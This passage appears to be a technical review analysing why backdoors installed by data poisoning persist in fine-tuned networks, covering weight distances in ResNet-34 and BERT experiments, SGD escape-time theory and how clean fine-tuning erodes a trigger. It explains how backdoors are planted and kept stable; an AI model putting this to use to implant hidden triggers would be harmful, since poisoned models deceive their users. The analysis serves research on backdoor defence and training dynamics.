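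At low learning rates, even training from random weights looks more like descent than a random walk. Chen, Qu and Gong (2020), in *Anomalous diffusion dynamics of learning in deep neural networks*, trained a 14-layer network on CIFAR-10 and measured displacement within windows of 1,000 steps. At a learning rate of 0.1, the weights moved faster than a random walk early in training and slower than one later. At 0.001, the rate Zhang and colleagues used for fine-tuning, the squared displacement in windows that began in the first 5,000 steps grew as the square of time, as it does for an object moving steadily in one direction.

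Physicists who compared neural networks with glasses, in which barriers trap particles, found little sign of trapping in the networks. *Comparing Dynamics* (2018), a numerical study, attributes the slowdown of training to a growing number of flat directions and reports no barrier crossing. The exception was networks with too few weights for their task, which behaved like glasses. In *Glassy dynamics in deep neural networks* (2024), Kerr Winter and Janssen trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with artificial noise added to gradient descent. They saw no "caging", the long confinement of a particle by its surroundings that is typical of glasses.

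So the exponential law is a poor basis for claiming that distant minima are out of reach, though the claim may still be right. Fine-tuning is unlikely to move the weights far if a good minimum lies nearby and downhill and the noise is too weak to carry them past it.

### The distances on CIFAR-10

For their main distance measurements, Zhang and colleagues used ResNet-34, a 34-layer image network, with a clean accuracy of 94.72% on CIFAR-10. The attacker's target class for images with the five-pixel trigger was always class 0. They fine-tuned the clean model on either 640 images or the full training set, and also trained a backdoored model from random weights. In some runs they added an L2 penalty proportional to the squared distance from the clean weights.

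| Start | Training images | L2 penalty | ASR | Clean accuracy | Distance from clean weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | 640 | no | 97.63% | 93.58% | 1.51 |
| Clean | 640 | yes | 93.48% | 93.68% | 0.88 |
| Clean | all | no | 99.35% | 94.79% | 2.11 |
| Clean | all | yes | 98.21% | 94.22% | 1.10 |
| Random | all | no | 99.57% | 94.74% | 44.10 |
| Random | all | yes | 97.89% | 94.50% | 1.45 |

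ResNet-34 has about 21 million weights, so a distance of 2.11 means a typical change of 0.0005 per weight, and a distance of 44.1 means about 0.01. The figures in the table come from the epoch of each run with the highest sum of ASR and clean accuracy. That may not be the last epoch, so the weights may not be exactly at a minimum.

The run on 640 images reached a distance of 1.51 after 2,000 steps, and the run on all images reached only 2.11 after 20,000. A random walk on a flat loss would have gone about three times as far in the longer run as in the shorter one. The logarithmic law predicts 1.97 for the longer run, which is close. But weights that settle into a minimum also stop moving away, so we can't tell which explanation is right from two runs on different amounts of data.

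In the fine-tuning runs, the penalty cut the distance from the clean weights by 40% to 50% and lowered the ASR by one to four percentage points. Fine-tuning without a penalty therefore moves the weights somewhat farther than a working backdoor requires, as the experiments with a box around the weights also showed.

The last row is the most surprising, because with the penalty, a run from random weights finished closer to the clean model than ordinary fine-tuning did. As Zhang and colleagues write it, the penalty adds a curvature of about 0.095 in every direction, 190 times as much as their weight decay. At a learning rate of 0.1 with momentum 0.9, the penalty alone would bring any starting weights to the clean ones within a few hundred steps. So for nearly all of its length, this run was in effect fine-tuning from the clean model at a high learning rate, with a penalty keeping it near the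 clean weights.

With two weaker penalties, runs from random weights ended at intermediate distances from the clean model, 9.1 and 9.9, with an ASR above 99% and clean accuracy near 95%. Backdoored weights of similar quality evidently exist at many distances from the clean model. Similar outputs don't imply nearby weights either. A randomly initialized network that learned the backdoor while also learning to imitate the clean model's outputs ended 49.5 away. Conversely, the clean network moved only 1.95 when fine-tuned on 640 images to imitate a different ResNet-34.

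Zhang and colleagues also plotted two-dimensional slices of the loss. In these slices, the backdoored model trained from scratch sits in a separate basin of the clean loss, while the fine-tuned models share a basin with the clean one. The plots shade the clean loss and mark where the backdoor works, but they don't show the mixed loss, which has to rise for training to leave θ*. A slice can also make two regions look separate when a path outside the plane connects them.

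### Starting point or step size?

The runs that ended at 2.11 and 44.1 also differed in learning rate. Fine-tuning used 0.001 throughout, while training from scratch used 0.1 for 150 epochs and 0.01 for another 50. With at least 390 steps per epoch, the learning rates summed over all steps come to about 6,000 for training from scratch, compared with 20 for fine-tuning.

The difference in noise is just as large. On a flat loss, with equally noisy gradients, noise alone would move the weights about 170 times as far under the from-scratch schedule as in fine-tuning. The measured distances differ by a factor of 21. This calculation shows that step size is too large a factor to ignore, but it doesn't show that noise caused the measured difference, because curvature and weight decay limit how far the weights move in real training.

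The distance of 44.1 may also have little to do with the backdoor, because a second clean model trained from a new random start would probably lie about as far away.

The most useful comparison would be to fine-tune the clean model on the same poisoned data with the from-scratch schedule, starting at a learning rate of 0.1 and with no penalty. The starting point would explain the closeness if the weights ended a few units away, and the small steps would explain it if they ended tens of units away. A matching run on clean data would show how much of the distance was due to the poison. Training from random weights at a learning rate of 0.001 would be less informative, because those weights begin far from the clean model.

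It is hard to predict whether the weights will stay in the clean model's valley. With momentum 0.9, gradient descent becomes unstable where the curvature exceeds 3.8/η, where η is the learning rate. That limit is 380 at a learning rate of 0.01 and 38 at 0.1. The clean model finished training at 0.01. If its largest curvature lies between those limits, restarting at 0.1 would drive the weights up the sides of their valley even without gradient noise, and they might settle in a different one.

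No study seems to have made this comparison for backdoored models. The run with the L2 penalty comes closest, since it began at 0.1 and ended nearby, but the penalty would have kept the weights there anyway. *SoK* (2023), a systematic comparison of triggers for image classifiers, compared training from scratch with fine-tuning a clean model and found backdoors easier to install from scratch, but that result concerns attack success rather than distance.

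The opposite case, in which a defender fine-tunes a backdoored model on clean data, provides some indirect evidence. In *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024), ordinary fine-tuning lowered the clean loss but left the weights in a region where the backdoor loss was still low. Moving them a little farther in the same direction raised the backdoor loss sharply. Here too, fine-tuning stopped near its starting point, which suggests that it generally does so whether or not the data is poisoned.

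### Batch size and distance travelled

Both runs used a batch size of 128, so batch size can't explain the gap between 2.11 and 44.1, but it does affect how far the weights move during training. Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016), in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, trained six networks from five random starts each, with batches of either 256 examples or a tenth of the training set, until the loss stopped improving. The small-batch runs ended 3 to 10 times as far from their starting points as the large-batch runs. They attributed this to the noise of small batches pushing the weights out of sharp minima until they reach one flat enough to hold them.

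Hoffer and colleagues put more weight on the number of updates. One pass through CIFAR-10 takes about 195 updates with batches of 256, but only 10 with batches of 5,000. At a given number of updates, the distances in their runs differed much less between batch sizes, though they grew fastest with batches of 128 and more slowly with larger ones. They then gave large batches as many updates as small ones and raised the learning rate in proportion to the square root of the batch size, which keeps the noise in each update constant. They also changed how the network normalizes its activations within a batch. Together these changes raised the large-batch accuracy of their 44-layer network from 86.1% to 93.07%, slightly above the small-batch result of 92.83%.

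The logarithmic law doesn't easily explain the factor of 3 to 10. After 100 passes through CIFAR-10, a run with batches of 256 has made about 19,500 updates, and one with batches of 5,000 has made 1,000. The ratio of the logarithms is only 1.4. A random walk with steps of equal length gives a ratio of 4.4, which is within the range. Equal steps are a reasonable assumption because Keskar and colleagues used Adam, an optimizer that rescales its steps so that their length depends little on the noise. This is only a rough check, because they trained until the loss stopped improving, so the two kinds of run may have made different numbers of passes.

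In the formula that Kunin and colleagues tested for plain SGD with momentum, the typical step length is proportional to η/√B, where η is the learning rate and B is the batch size. Batch size had less effect on the exponent that describes how displacement grows with time. Chen, Qu and Gong found that, early in training, this exponent varied by no more than about 15% between batch sizes of 128 and 1,024.

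Another experiment by Keskar and colleagues is closer to fine-tuning. They saved a network after each of 100 epochs of small-batch training, then trained every saved copy for another 100 epochs with large batches. Large-batch training from early copies still ended in sharp minima with poorer test accuracy, while training from later copies ended in flat minima with good accuracy. Once small-batch training had found a good region, large-batch training, which has little noise, apparently stayed there. They didn't measure how far the weights moved in this experiment, but the result fits the idea that low-noise training settles into whatever minimum lies below its starting point.

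### How readily a model takes up a trigger

*Backdoor Learning Curves* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) measures how much influence the poison needs to bring training to a backdoored minimum, which distance alone doesn't show. It multiplies the loss on poisoned examples by a factor β, which it raises from 0, where the model is clean, to 1, where the poisoned examples count in full. At each value it finds the weights that minimize the total loss. The backdoor learning curve plots the loss of these models on triggered test inputs against β. A steep drop at the start means that the model learns the trigger easily, but the horizontal axis is the poison's influence, not training time.

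The slope at β = 0 contains the same quantity as the shift formula. If training and test triggers have the same effect, and full weight corresponds to a poisoning ratio r, the slope is

−r g*ᵀ H⁻¹ g*

where H includes any penalty on large weights. To compare models, Cinà and colleagues reverse the sign and squeeze the slope into a score between −1 and 1 by taking 2/π times its arctangent. In the earlier example with two weights and r = 0.1, a backdoor along the flat axis has a slope of −2.5 and a score of 0.76. Along the steep axis, the slope is −0.025 and the score 0.02.

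In their experiments with simple classifiers, more poison, a larger or more visible trigger, and weaker regularization all made the curves steeper. Some strongly regularized classifiers kept high accuracy on clean inputs while the backdoor failed. The formula may explain this, since a penalty that adds 0.36 to every curvature reduces the slope along the flat axis from −2.5 to −0.25 but barely affects the steep axis, where the clean data already determine the weight. When the backdoor succeeded in a linear classifier, the weights grew in the corner of the image that contained the trigger, which is where the poison gradient should push them.

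For deep networks, Cinà and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 on a ten-class subset of ImageNet at a learning rate of 0.001. They estimated the slope from the drop in loss between β = 0 and a small positive value. Converting their scores back into losses shows that, with 5% poison and ten epochs, ResNet-18's backdoor loss fell by about 6.5 over the full range of β. It had already fallen by 1.4 after the first hundredth of that range and by 5.0 after the first tenth, so the network learned most of the backdoor while the poisoned samples still had little weight.

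The score is less useful here because it was above 0.995 for every network tested, even though attack success ranged from 42% to 95%. After ten epochs, ResNet-18 had the same score with 5% poison as with 15%, but the attack succeeded 42% of the time with 5% and 88% with 15%. A fast initial fall in the backdoor loss is evidently not enough to make the attack succeed on most inputs.

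## How batch size, learning rate, curvature and barrier height set the time to leave a minimum

SGD noise keeps the weights moving randomly around the backdoored minimum, and a long enough run of gradient errors in one direction could carry them over a barrier into another basin. Zhang and colleagues claim that this takes very long, based on a formula that Xie, Sato and Sugiyama (2020) derived in *A Diffusion Theory for Deep Learning Dynamics* by adapting a result from physics.

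### The Kramers escape problem

In 1940 the physicist Hendrik Kramers worked out how long a particle needs, on average, to leave a valley when random molecular collisions keep pushing it around. In the simplest version, friction is so strong that the particle moves only while something pushes it, which also describes SGD without momentum. The noise has the same strength D everywhere. This D is the diffusion coefficient: on flat ground, the mean squared distance travelled in one dimension would be 2D times the elapsed time. The mean escape time is then

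τ = 2π / √(H_a |H_b|) · exp(ΔL/D)

where H_a is the curvature at the minimum a, H_b is the (negative) curvature at the top of the pass b, and ΔL is the barrier height.

The formula comes from picturing many training runs in the same valley. After a while, their density at a point depends only on its height h above the bottom, in proportion to exp(−h/D). If P is the density at the bottom, the valley holds about P√(2πD/H_a) runs, which is fewer for a sharper valley because it is narrower. About P exp(−ΔL/D) √(D|H_b|/2π) runs cross the pass per unit of time. Dividing the first number by the second gives the formula.

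The noise has a much larger effect than the curvature. With ΔL = 0.01 and both curvatures equal to 10, halving the noise D from 0.002 to 0.001 raises the escape time from 93 to about 14,000. Doubling both curvatures only halves the time.

With many weights, the other curvatures affect the escape time only through a factor in front of the exponential. *Is Stochastic Gradient Descent Effective?* (2025) dates the first rigorous proof of this many-weight version of Kramers' law to 2004. The law is exact only in the limit of noise much weaker than the barrier, but its accuracy falls slowly as the noise grows. *Non-Equilibrium Stochastic Dynamics as a Unified Framework for Insight and Repetitive Learning* (2026) found it a fair approximation in simulations where the noise strength D was about a fifth of the barrier height.

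### Noise that follows the curvature

SGD noise is stronger in some directions than in others. Its covariance is C = Σ/B, and near a minimum, where the average gradient is almost zero, Σ is simply the average of g gᵀ over the gradients g of single examples. For a loss that is a negative log-probability, this average is close to the Hessian H if the model's probabilities match the data. Xie and colleagues therefore set

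C ≈ H/B

Logistic regression shows why the noise covariance is close to H/B. A single example with input x has the gradient g = (p − y)x, where y is its label, 0 or 1, and p is the probability that the model gives to label 1. So g gᵀ is (p − y)² x xᵀ. If a share p of the examples with a given p have label 1, (p − y)² averages p(1 − p), and the average of g gᵀ is exactly the Hessian. Xie and colleagues checked the relation on a three-layer network trained on MNIST and found a correlation of up to 0.999 between the entries of the two matrices. On Avila, a dataset of measurements from medieval manuscript pages, the noise covariance was 1.004 times H/B.

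One SGD step lasts a time η and adds noise with covariance η²C, so the diffusion coefficient is ηC/2, or

D ≈ ηH/(2B)

The noise is now strongest in the sharp directions, where the pull back to the minimum is also strongest. The two effects cancel, so the weights jitter equally far in every direction, with a variance of η/(2B). At η = 0.01 and B = 128, the standard deviation is 0.00625. In a direction with curvature 10, the loss has risen by 0.01 at a distance of 0.045 from the minimum, or about 7 standard deviations. At curvature 5, the same height is 10 standard deviations away, and a random fluctuation is far less likely to reach it. Under uniform noise, the jitter would be wider in flat directions, which would offset the extra distance.

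The full result of Xie and colleagues is

τ = (2π/|H_be|) · exp[ (2BΔL/η) · ( s/H_ae + (1 − s)/|H_be| ) ]

with these symbols:

- τ is the mean escape time, in units of the learning rate times the number of steps, so the number of steps is τ/η.
- B is the batch size, η the learning rate and ΔL the barrier height.
- e is the escape direction, the one in which the most probable path leaves the basin.
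- H_ae is the curvature along e at the minimum, and H_be is the curvature along e at the pass, which is negative.
- s is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the path. It is the share of the climb on which the formula uses the noise at the minimum. For the rest it uses the noise at the pass.

Using only two noise levels is a crude approximation. The curvature changes from positive to negative along the path, so at some point it is zero, and D ≈ η|H|/(2B) would give no noise there. If that rule held along the whole path, escape would be impossible. It holds only near the minimum and the pass, and s stands in for the effect of the noise between them.

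The derivation also assumes that the loss is quadratic near the minimum and the pass, that the runs inside the basin have settled into a steady distribution, and that the noise is weak compared with the barrier, which Xie and colleagues take to mean ΔL/D above 6. It treats SGD as a continuous process with Gaussian noise and considers only one escape path. If there are several, their escape rates add, so a thousand equally easy paths make escape a thousand times faster than one would.

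### A numerical example

With B = 128, ΔL = 0.01, s = 0.5 and a curvature of 10 at both the minimum and the pass, the exponent is 0.256/η. The table gives the mean number of steps to escape, and its last column shows the effect of halving the curvature at the minimum with the pass unchanged.

| Learning rate η | Curvature 10 at the minimum | Curvature 5 at the minimum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 80 | 290 |
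| 0.01 | 8 × 10¹² | 3 × 10¹⁸ |
| 0.001 | 10¹¹⁴ | 4 × 10¹⁶⁹ |

A run with a learning rate of 0.1 leaves the minimum almost at once. At 0.01 it would need 8 trillion steps, and at 0.001 it would never leave in practice. The figures for 0.1 are rough because ΔL/D is 2.6 at the higher curvature, well below 6.

Halving the curvature raises the exponent by 50% in every row, which multiplies the escape time by 3.6 at η = 0.1 and by about 360,000 at η = 0.01. Doubling the barrier height or the batch size doubles the exponent. If batch size and learning rate both increase tenfold, the exponent stays the same and the number of steps falls tenfold, because each step covers more time.

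These escape times are averages, and the actual time varies randomly between runs. The chance of escaping within t steps is 1 − exp(−t/m), where m is the mean number of steps to escape. A run of 20,000 steps at η = 0.01 therefore has about a 2 in a billion chance of escaping.

Over a very long time, SGD would divide its steps between two neighbouring valleys in proportion to their escape times, and so spend nearly all of them in the flatter one. *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) applies Kramers' rates to a model with one sharp and one flat valley, and also finds that uneven SGD noise biases SGD towards the flat one more than uniform noise does. Reaching this long-run split takes many crossings, and crossings stop as the learning rate decays. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), a review,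 compares this to freezing. In the table, a typical learning-rate cut from 0.1 to 0.01 takes the run from frequent crossings to none. Fine-tuning at 0.001 starts out frozen unless the barriers are extremely low.

### How well the tests support the formula

Xie and colleagues first tested their formula on the Styblinski–Tang function, a standard test for optimizers, whose one-dimensional version has two valleys separated by a barrier. They used ten dimensions, started SGD at the bottom of the deepest valley and counted the steps until it left, repeating this 100 times for each setting. The logarithm of the escape rate was linear in the batch size B, in the inverse learning rate 1/η and in 1/k, where k is a factor by which they multiplied all the curvatures, with correlations above 0.99.

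They then trained networks with one hidden layer of ten neurons on Avila and three other small datasets, which cover banknotes, fetal heart monitoring and faults in electric drives. The same linear relations held for escape times between about 50 and 100,000 steps. But nobody knows where the passes are in such a network, so the researchers counted a run as escaped when any weight had moved by more than 0.05. The region within that limit may contain several minima, or its edge may lie on the slope of a single valley.

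Another of their tests suggests that this criterion has little to do with passes. They used logistic regression on random labels, with a box of ±0.1 around the origin, and again found the predicted dependence on batch size, learning rate and curvature. Logistic regression has no passes, so the exponential law there must come from noise pushing the weights up the side of a bowl. The network tests may show no more than that, in which case they support the H_ae term but are no evidence for the H_be term. Most of the network tests also used a batch size of 1, where the Gaussian approximation is weakest.

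Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, tested escape over a barrier of known height. They used a three-layer linear network with 170 weights. With a suitable penalty on large weights, its loss has a minimum where the network has learned only one of the data's two features, and a better minimum where it has learned both. From random weights, the network reached the two-feature minimum in about 10 epochs. When it started in the one-feature minimum, it stayed there for about 5,500 epochs and then left abruptly.

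Ersoy and Wiesner then varied the learning rate between 0.0005 and 0.005 at a batch size of 64. The logarithm of the escape time was nearly linear in B/η, with an R² of 0.991. The slope corresponded to a barrier of 0.15, but the lowest path out rises by only 0.003. They attribute the difference to the other 169 directions. For uniform noise, however, Kramers' law includes those directions only in the factor in front of the exponential, so they can't change the slope. The slope measures the barrier divided by the noise strength, and they knew that strength only up to a constant, so weaker noise than they assumed is at least as good an explanation. The experiment supports the dependence on the learning rate much better than it supports any calculation of escape times from a measured barrier.

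### Momentum and Adam

Most training uses momentum or Adam instead of plain SGD. *Adaptive Inertia* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2020) extends the theory to both. Standard momentum with coefficient β multiplies the exponent by (1 − β), which is equivalent to dividing the learning rate by (1 − β). With β = 0.9, a learning rate of 0.001 therefore gives the same exponent as 0.01 without momentum. Momentum does not change the preference for flat minima.

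Adam's rescaling makes its steps relatively larger in flat directions. For an idealized Adam, the exponent becomes

(2√B ΔL/η) · ( s/√H_ae + (1 − s)/√|H_be| )

For Adam, the batch size and the curvatures appear under square roots, so quadrupling the batch size only doubles the exponent. Halving the curvature at the minimum raises the exponent by 21% in the numerical example, compared with 50% for SGD. Adam therefore has a weaker preference for flat minima than SGD, which Xie and colleagues offer as one reason it often generalizes worse. This analysis assumes that Adam uses the full covariance of the gradients, whereas the real algorithm tracks one number per weight.

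*Combining Adam and its Inverse Counterpart to Enhance Generalization* (2026) uses the same theory to design an optimizer that pairs Adam with a variant meant to leave sharp minima sooner. It compares the two by their mean escape times. The formula is therefore still in use for adaptive optimizers, but the paper does not provide a new test of the formula's assumptions.

### Applying the formula to a backdoored minimum

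Zhang and colleagues write the formula as

log τ = log τ₀ + (B/η)(C₁/κ + C₂) ΔL

where κ is the curvature at the minimum and τ₀, C₁ and C₂ collect the other terms. They argue that B/η is large in modern training, that optimizers tend to find flat minima, so κ is small, and that ΔL is large because the small weight change succeeds in installing a backdoor. It follows that SGD will not leave θ*. They treat τ as a number of steps, which leaves out a factor of 1/η, but a factor of a thousand hardly matters next to exponentials of this size.

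The claim about B/η, the ratio of batch size to learning rate, is true of the paper's own fine-tuning, where the effective ratio for the image networks was 12,800 with momentum 0.9. It is less true of modern training in general, since the same networks began training from scratch at a ratio of 128.

The support for flatness is weaker. Zhang and colleagues did not measure the curvature at θ*. They describe κ as the curvature near the clean minimum, but in the formula it should be the curvature of the mixed loss at the backdoored minimum. The Hessian there is roughly (H + rH_b)/(1 + r), where H_b is now the Hessian of the backdoor loss. Along the flat axis of the earlier two-weight example, with r = 0.5, the mixed loss has a curvature of 0.19, nearly five times that of the clean loss. The escape path may also follow a sharper direction.

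The claim about the barrier is the weakest. Zhang and colleagues first use ΔL* for the fall in backdoor loss that is enough to install the backdoor, and later for the height of the basin around θ*. The fall is the difference in backdoor loss between θ and θ*, whereas the barrier is the rise in the mixed loss from θ* to the lowest pass in any direction. If the mixed loss is 1.67 at θ, as in an earlier example, and almost zero at θ*, going straight back to θ would mean a climb of about 1.67, but a pass in another direction could be 0.001 high, or 10. The backdoor's success doesn't determine which. Zhang and colleagues didn't measure the barrier around such a minimum and, as far as the published record shows, nobody else has either.

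The table gives the barrier height at which the mean escape time equals the 20,000 steps of the longer fine-tuning runs. It assumes an effective learning rate of 0.01, s = 0.5 and the same curvature at the minimum and the pass.

| Curvature | Barrier height for a mean escape time of 20,000 steps |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.00014 |
| 10 | 0.0023 |
| 100 | 0.032 |

These barriers are very low compared with a fall of several units in the backdoor loss. Having many exits would raise the required height only slightly. At curvature 10, each tenfold increase in the number of exits adds 0.0009, so a million equally easy exits would bring the required height to only 0.008. The conclusion that fine-tuning stays at the nearby minimum is therefore probably right, and it needs a much weaker premise than the one Zhang and colleagues gave. The conclusion depends mainly on their small learning rate.

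At a learning rate of 0.1 with the same momentum and a curvature of 10, the barrier would have to be about 0.4 to keep the weights in the minimum for 20,000 steps. This estimate is rough because the theory assumes small steps. *Stochastic learning flow* (2026) gives an example in which a large enough learning rate makes the weights leave a sharp minimum even without batch noise. The formula is also unhelpful if a path with no barrier connects θ* to another minimum, since ΔL is then zero and the weights can drift.

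For text, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the language model BERT using AdamW, a version of Adam, with batches of 8 and a learning rate of 0.00002. With ΔL = 0.01 and both curvatures at 10, the formula for Adam gives an exponent of about 900. As before, the learning rate is so small that escape is practically impossible.

### When the noise shrinks with the loss

Mori, Ziyin and colleagues (2021), in *Power-law escape rate of SGD*, object that the noise depends on the loss as well as on the curvature. If a model fits every training example perfectly, the gradient on each example is zero, so SGD has no noise and cannot leave the minimum. The formula of Xie and colleagues still gives a finite escape time in this case.

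Mori and colleagues worked with the squared loss, half the squared error of a prediction. The gradient for one example is the error times the gradient of the network's output. If the size of the error is unrelated to the output's gradient, the noise covariance near a minimum θ* is approximately

C(θ) ≈ (2L(θ)/B) · H(θ*)

This has the same shape as H/B, but its size is proportional to the current loss. To handle it, they measure time on a clock that runs faster where the loss is high. On that clock the noise is constant, and the weights descend the logarithm of the loss instead of the loss itself. The barrier becomes log L(θˢ) − log L(θ*), where θˢ is the pass, and the escape rate, which is the inverse of the mean escape time, is

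rate ≈ ( √(h|hˢ|) / 2π ) · [ L(θˢ)/L(θ*) ]^−(B/(ηh) + 1 − n/2)

Here h and hˢ are the curvatures along the escape direction at the minimum and the pass, and n is the number of large eigenvalues of the Hessian. The barrier's effect depends on the ratio of the losses at the minimum and the pass, so barriers of the same height can have very different effects. The next table lists the factor by which the barrier reduces the escape rate when B = 128, η = 0.1, h = 10 and n = 2, which makes both B/(ηh) and the whole exponent 128. The last column uses the formula of Xie and colleagues, with the curvature at the pass also set to 10.

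| Loss at the minimum | Loss at the pass | Factor, Mori and colleagues | Factor, Xie and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 3 × 10⁻³⁹ | 0.08 |
| 0.10 | 0.11 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.08 |
| 1.00 | 1.01 | 0.28 | 0.08 |

The barrier height is 0.01 in every row. This barrier is practically impassable when the loss at the minimum is low, but barely an obstacle when that loss is 1. The two formulas agree when the loss at the minimum is about ½ and the barrier is much smaller than that, because 2L/B is then about 1/B.

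This result is a power law in the ratio of the losses. The review that compares a falling learning rate to freezing calls it a power law in the learning rate, but the learning rate appears in the exponent. The logarithm of the escape time therefore still grows roughly in proportion to B/η, as it does for Xie and colleagues. In both formulas it also grows with 1/h. Xie and colleagues varied only batch size, learning rate and curvature in their tests, so the tests can't distinguish between the formulas.

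Mori and colleagues tested how escape time depends on the loss. They trained a network with one hidden layer of ten units to sort MNIST digits into even and odd, until the loss levelled off at 0.035. They then continued training with batches of 10 and measured how long the loss took to exceed various multiples of its starting value, averaging over 100 runs. The times followed a power law, and the exponents matched the formula with h = 95.6, the largest measured eigenvalue, and n = 9. They chose n to fit the results, though an independent estimate from the eigenvalues gave about 10 to 13. As in the tests by Xie and colleagues, no run had to cross an actual saddle point.

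Experiments on two networks trained on Fashion-MNIST (small images of clothing) and CIFAR-10 supported the claim about the noise. Late in training with the squared loss, the strength of the noise was roughly proportional to the loss. With cross-entropy, the negative log-probability that most classifiers use, the relation was less clear, and at very low loss the noise fell as the square of the loss. The same happens in logistic regression. If the model gives the correct label a probability of 99% on every example, the loss is 0.01 and (p − y)² is 0.0001, while p(1 − p) is 0.0099. The estimate H/B is then about a hundred times too high, because the model is more accurate than its probabilities imply.

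This helps the argument of Zhang and colleagues. A large fall in the backdoor loss means that the backdoor loss at θ* is low, though it does not show that the barrier is high. If the clean loss is low too, the noise at θ* is weak, and the loss at even a low pass is many times the loss at θ*. A successful backdoor would then be hard to leave because it fits its training data so well. However, Mori and colleagues derived their formula for the squared loss, while Zhang and colleagues trained classifiers and did not report the mixed loss they reached, so the argument is plausible but not quantified.

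Meng, Gong and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamic of Stochastic Gradient Descent with State-Dependent Noise*, had reached a related result a year earlier. In their model the noise has a fixed minimum strength and grows with the square of the distance from the minimum, because different batches disagree about the curvature as well as the gradient. The noise therefore gets stronger as the weights climb, which makes escape easier than it would be if the noise kept the strength it has at the bottom. In one dimension the exponential factor exp(X) turns into

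(1 + X/κ)^(κ − ½)

where κ is now the curvature divided by η times the variance of the curvature between batches. For a large κ this approaches exp(X) again. With X = 25.6, as in the example at η = 0.01, exp(X) is 1.3 × 10¹¹. The new factor is 7 × 10⁹ for κ = 100, but only about 170,000 for κ = 10.

Putting the noise of Mori and colleagues into this formula gives κ = B/(ηh), and 1 + X/κ then equals the ratio of the loss at the pass to the loss at the minimum. The exponents in the two accounts then differ only by one. Meng and colleagues measured the noise around minima of a small convolutional network and a ResNet-18, and found that it grew roughly with the square of the distance from the minimum. On a test function with two weights, noise of this kind reproduced how often SGD escaped within 500 steps, but constant noise of the same initial strength did not.

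Uniform or fixed noise is the least realistic assumption. Without it, the expected escape time is longer than the formula of Xie and colleagues predicts when the loss at the minimum is close to zero. Escape may be much faster when the loss is substantial, as it would be with many mislabelled or ambiguous examples.

### The dispute over heavy-tailed noise

All these theories treat the noise as Gaussian, so escape requires many small pushes that happen to add up. In 2019 Şimşekli and colleagues proposed that gradient noise instead has heavy tails, with occasional jumps so large that the variance is infinite. A single jump can then carry the weights out of the basin. In Meng and colleagues' summary of this theory, the escape time scales with the basin's width raised to a power α of at most 2, and does not depend on the barrier height. With α = 1.5, doubling the width makes the escape time 2.8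 times as long.

If that were right, Zhang and colleagues' argument would fail, because neither flatness nor a high barrier would by itself protect the backdoored minimum. A flat minimum would last longer only to the extent that its basin is wider.

Xie and colleagues dispute Şimşekli and colleagues' evidence for heavy-tailed gradient noise, which pooled the gradient components of all the weights as if they were samples of one random variable. The components differ enormously in scale because the noise follows the curvature, and a mixture of narrow and wide Gaussians has heavy tails. When Xie and colleagues compared different batches at the same weights, the noise looked Gaussian for batches of more than about 16 examples, in a small MNIST network and in a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Meng and colleagues add that the noise can't have infinite variance if the training inputs are bounded, as they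 usually are after normalization. In their model, the trained weights have a heavy-tailed distribution even though the noise in each step is Gaussian.

These objections seem strong against infinite variance but weaker against occasional large jumps, which can occur with finite variance. Theorists still consider heavy-tailed noise. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) compares the exponential, power-law and heavy-tailed accounts. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) notes that heavy tails could change escape qualitatively, but that with ordinary noise, larger batches and smaller steps make barriers harder to cross.

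The Gaussian theories are the better guide to Zhang and colleagues' image classifiers, which were trained with batches of 128. Their text classifiers used batches of 8, below the range in which Xie and colleagues found Gaussian noise. Even so, a jump would have to be very large to matter, because Adam's rescaling limits how far one unusual gradient can move the weights, and the learning rate was only 0.00002.

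## What later training on clean data does to the backdoor

During clean fine-tuning, the weights follow the clean loss, so the escape times calculated for the mixed loss no longer apply directly. The clean loss may slope downhill all the way from θ* to weights where the backdoor no longer works, in which case the backdoor can disappear within a few hundred steps. If the clean loss has a barrier along the way, the escape formulas apply again, but with the barrier height and curvatures of the clean loss.

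### The effect of one clean step

Let g_c and g_b be the gradients of the clean loss and the backdoor loss at the current weights. A clean step with learning rate η moves the weights by −ηg_c. To second order, this changes the backdoor loss by

−η g_b·g_c + (η²/2) g_cᵀ H_b g_c

where H_b is the Hessian of the backdoor loss. The first term is the first-order change given earlier. The second comes from curvature. Near a minimum of the backdoor loss, where that loss curves upwards, the second term is positive for a step in any direction, so it works against the backdoor.

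If the clean gradient is close to zero, as in a model that fits its clean data almost perfectly, the weights barely move. If the clean and backdoor gradients point in broadly the same direction, a small clean step reinforces the backdoor by lowering its loss too. This can't happen exactly at θ* with the original clean data, because the gradients are opposed there, but it can happen if poisoned training stopped short of the minimum or if the new clean data differ from the old. If the gradients conflict, clean training erodes the backdoor.

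For a numerical example, take g_b = (0.3, 0.4), a backdoor loss with curvature 2 in every direction, and η = 0.1.

| Clean gradient g_c | First term | Second term | Change in backdoor loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.6, 0.8), same direction as g_b | −0.05 | +0.01 | −0.04 |
| (0.8, −0.6), perpendicular | 0 | +0.01 | +0.01 |
| (−0.6, −0.8), opposite | +0.05 | +0.01 | +0.06 |

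With η = 1, the first term is ten times as large and the second a hundred times. Even a step using the clean gradient that agrees with g_b then raises the backdoor loss by 0.5, because it overshoots the minimum of that loss.

This doesn't yet show that a high learning rate is worse for the backdoor than many small steps. If the clean gradient stayed constant, ten steps at 0.1 would end at the same weights as one step at 1. Batch noise is different, because the errors of successive batches are independent and don't add up in a straight line. On average, noise raises the backdoor loss in each step by a further

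η² tr(H_b Σ) / (2B)

where Σ is the covariance of the clean gradients of single examples, and tr denotes the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. This term is large if the backdoor loss curves strongly in directions where clean gradients vary. As with the total noise calculated earlier, the sum over a run is proportional to Tη/B, where T is the sum of the learning rates. So at a given T, a higher learning rate or a smaller batch should erode the backdoor more.

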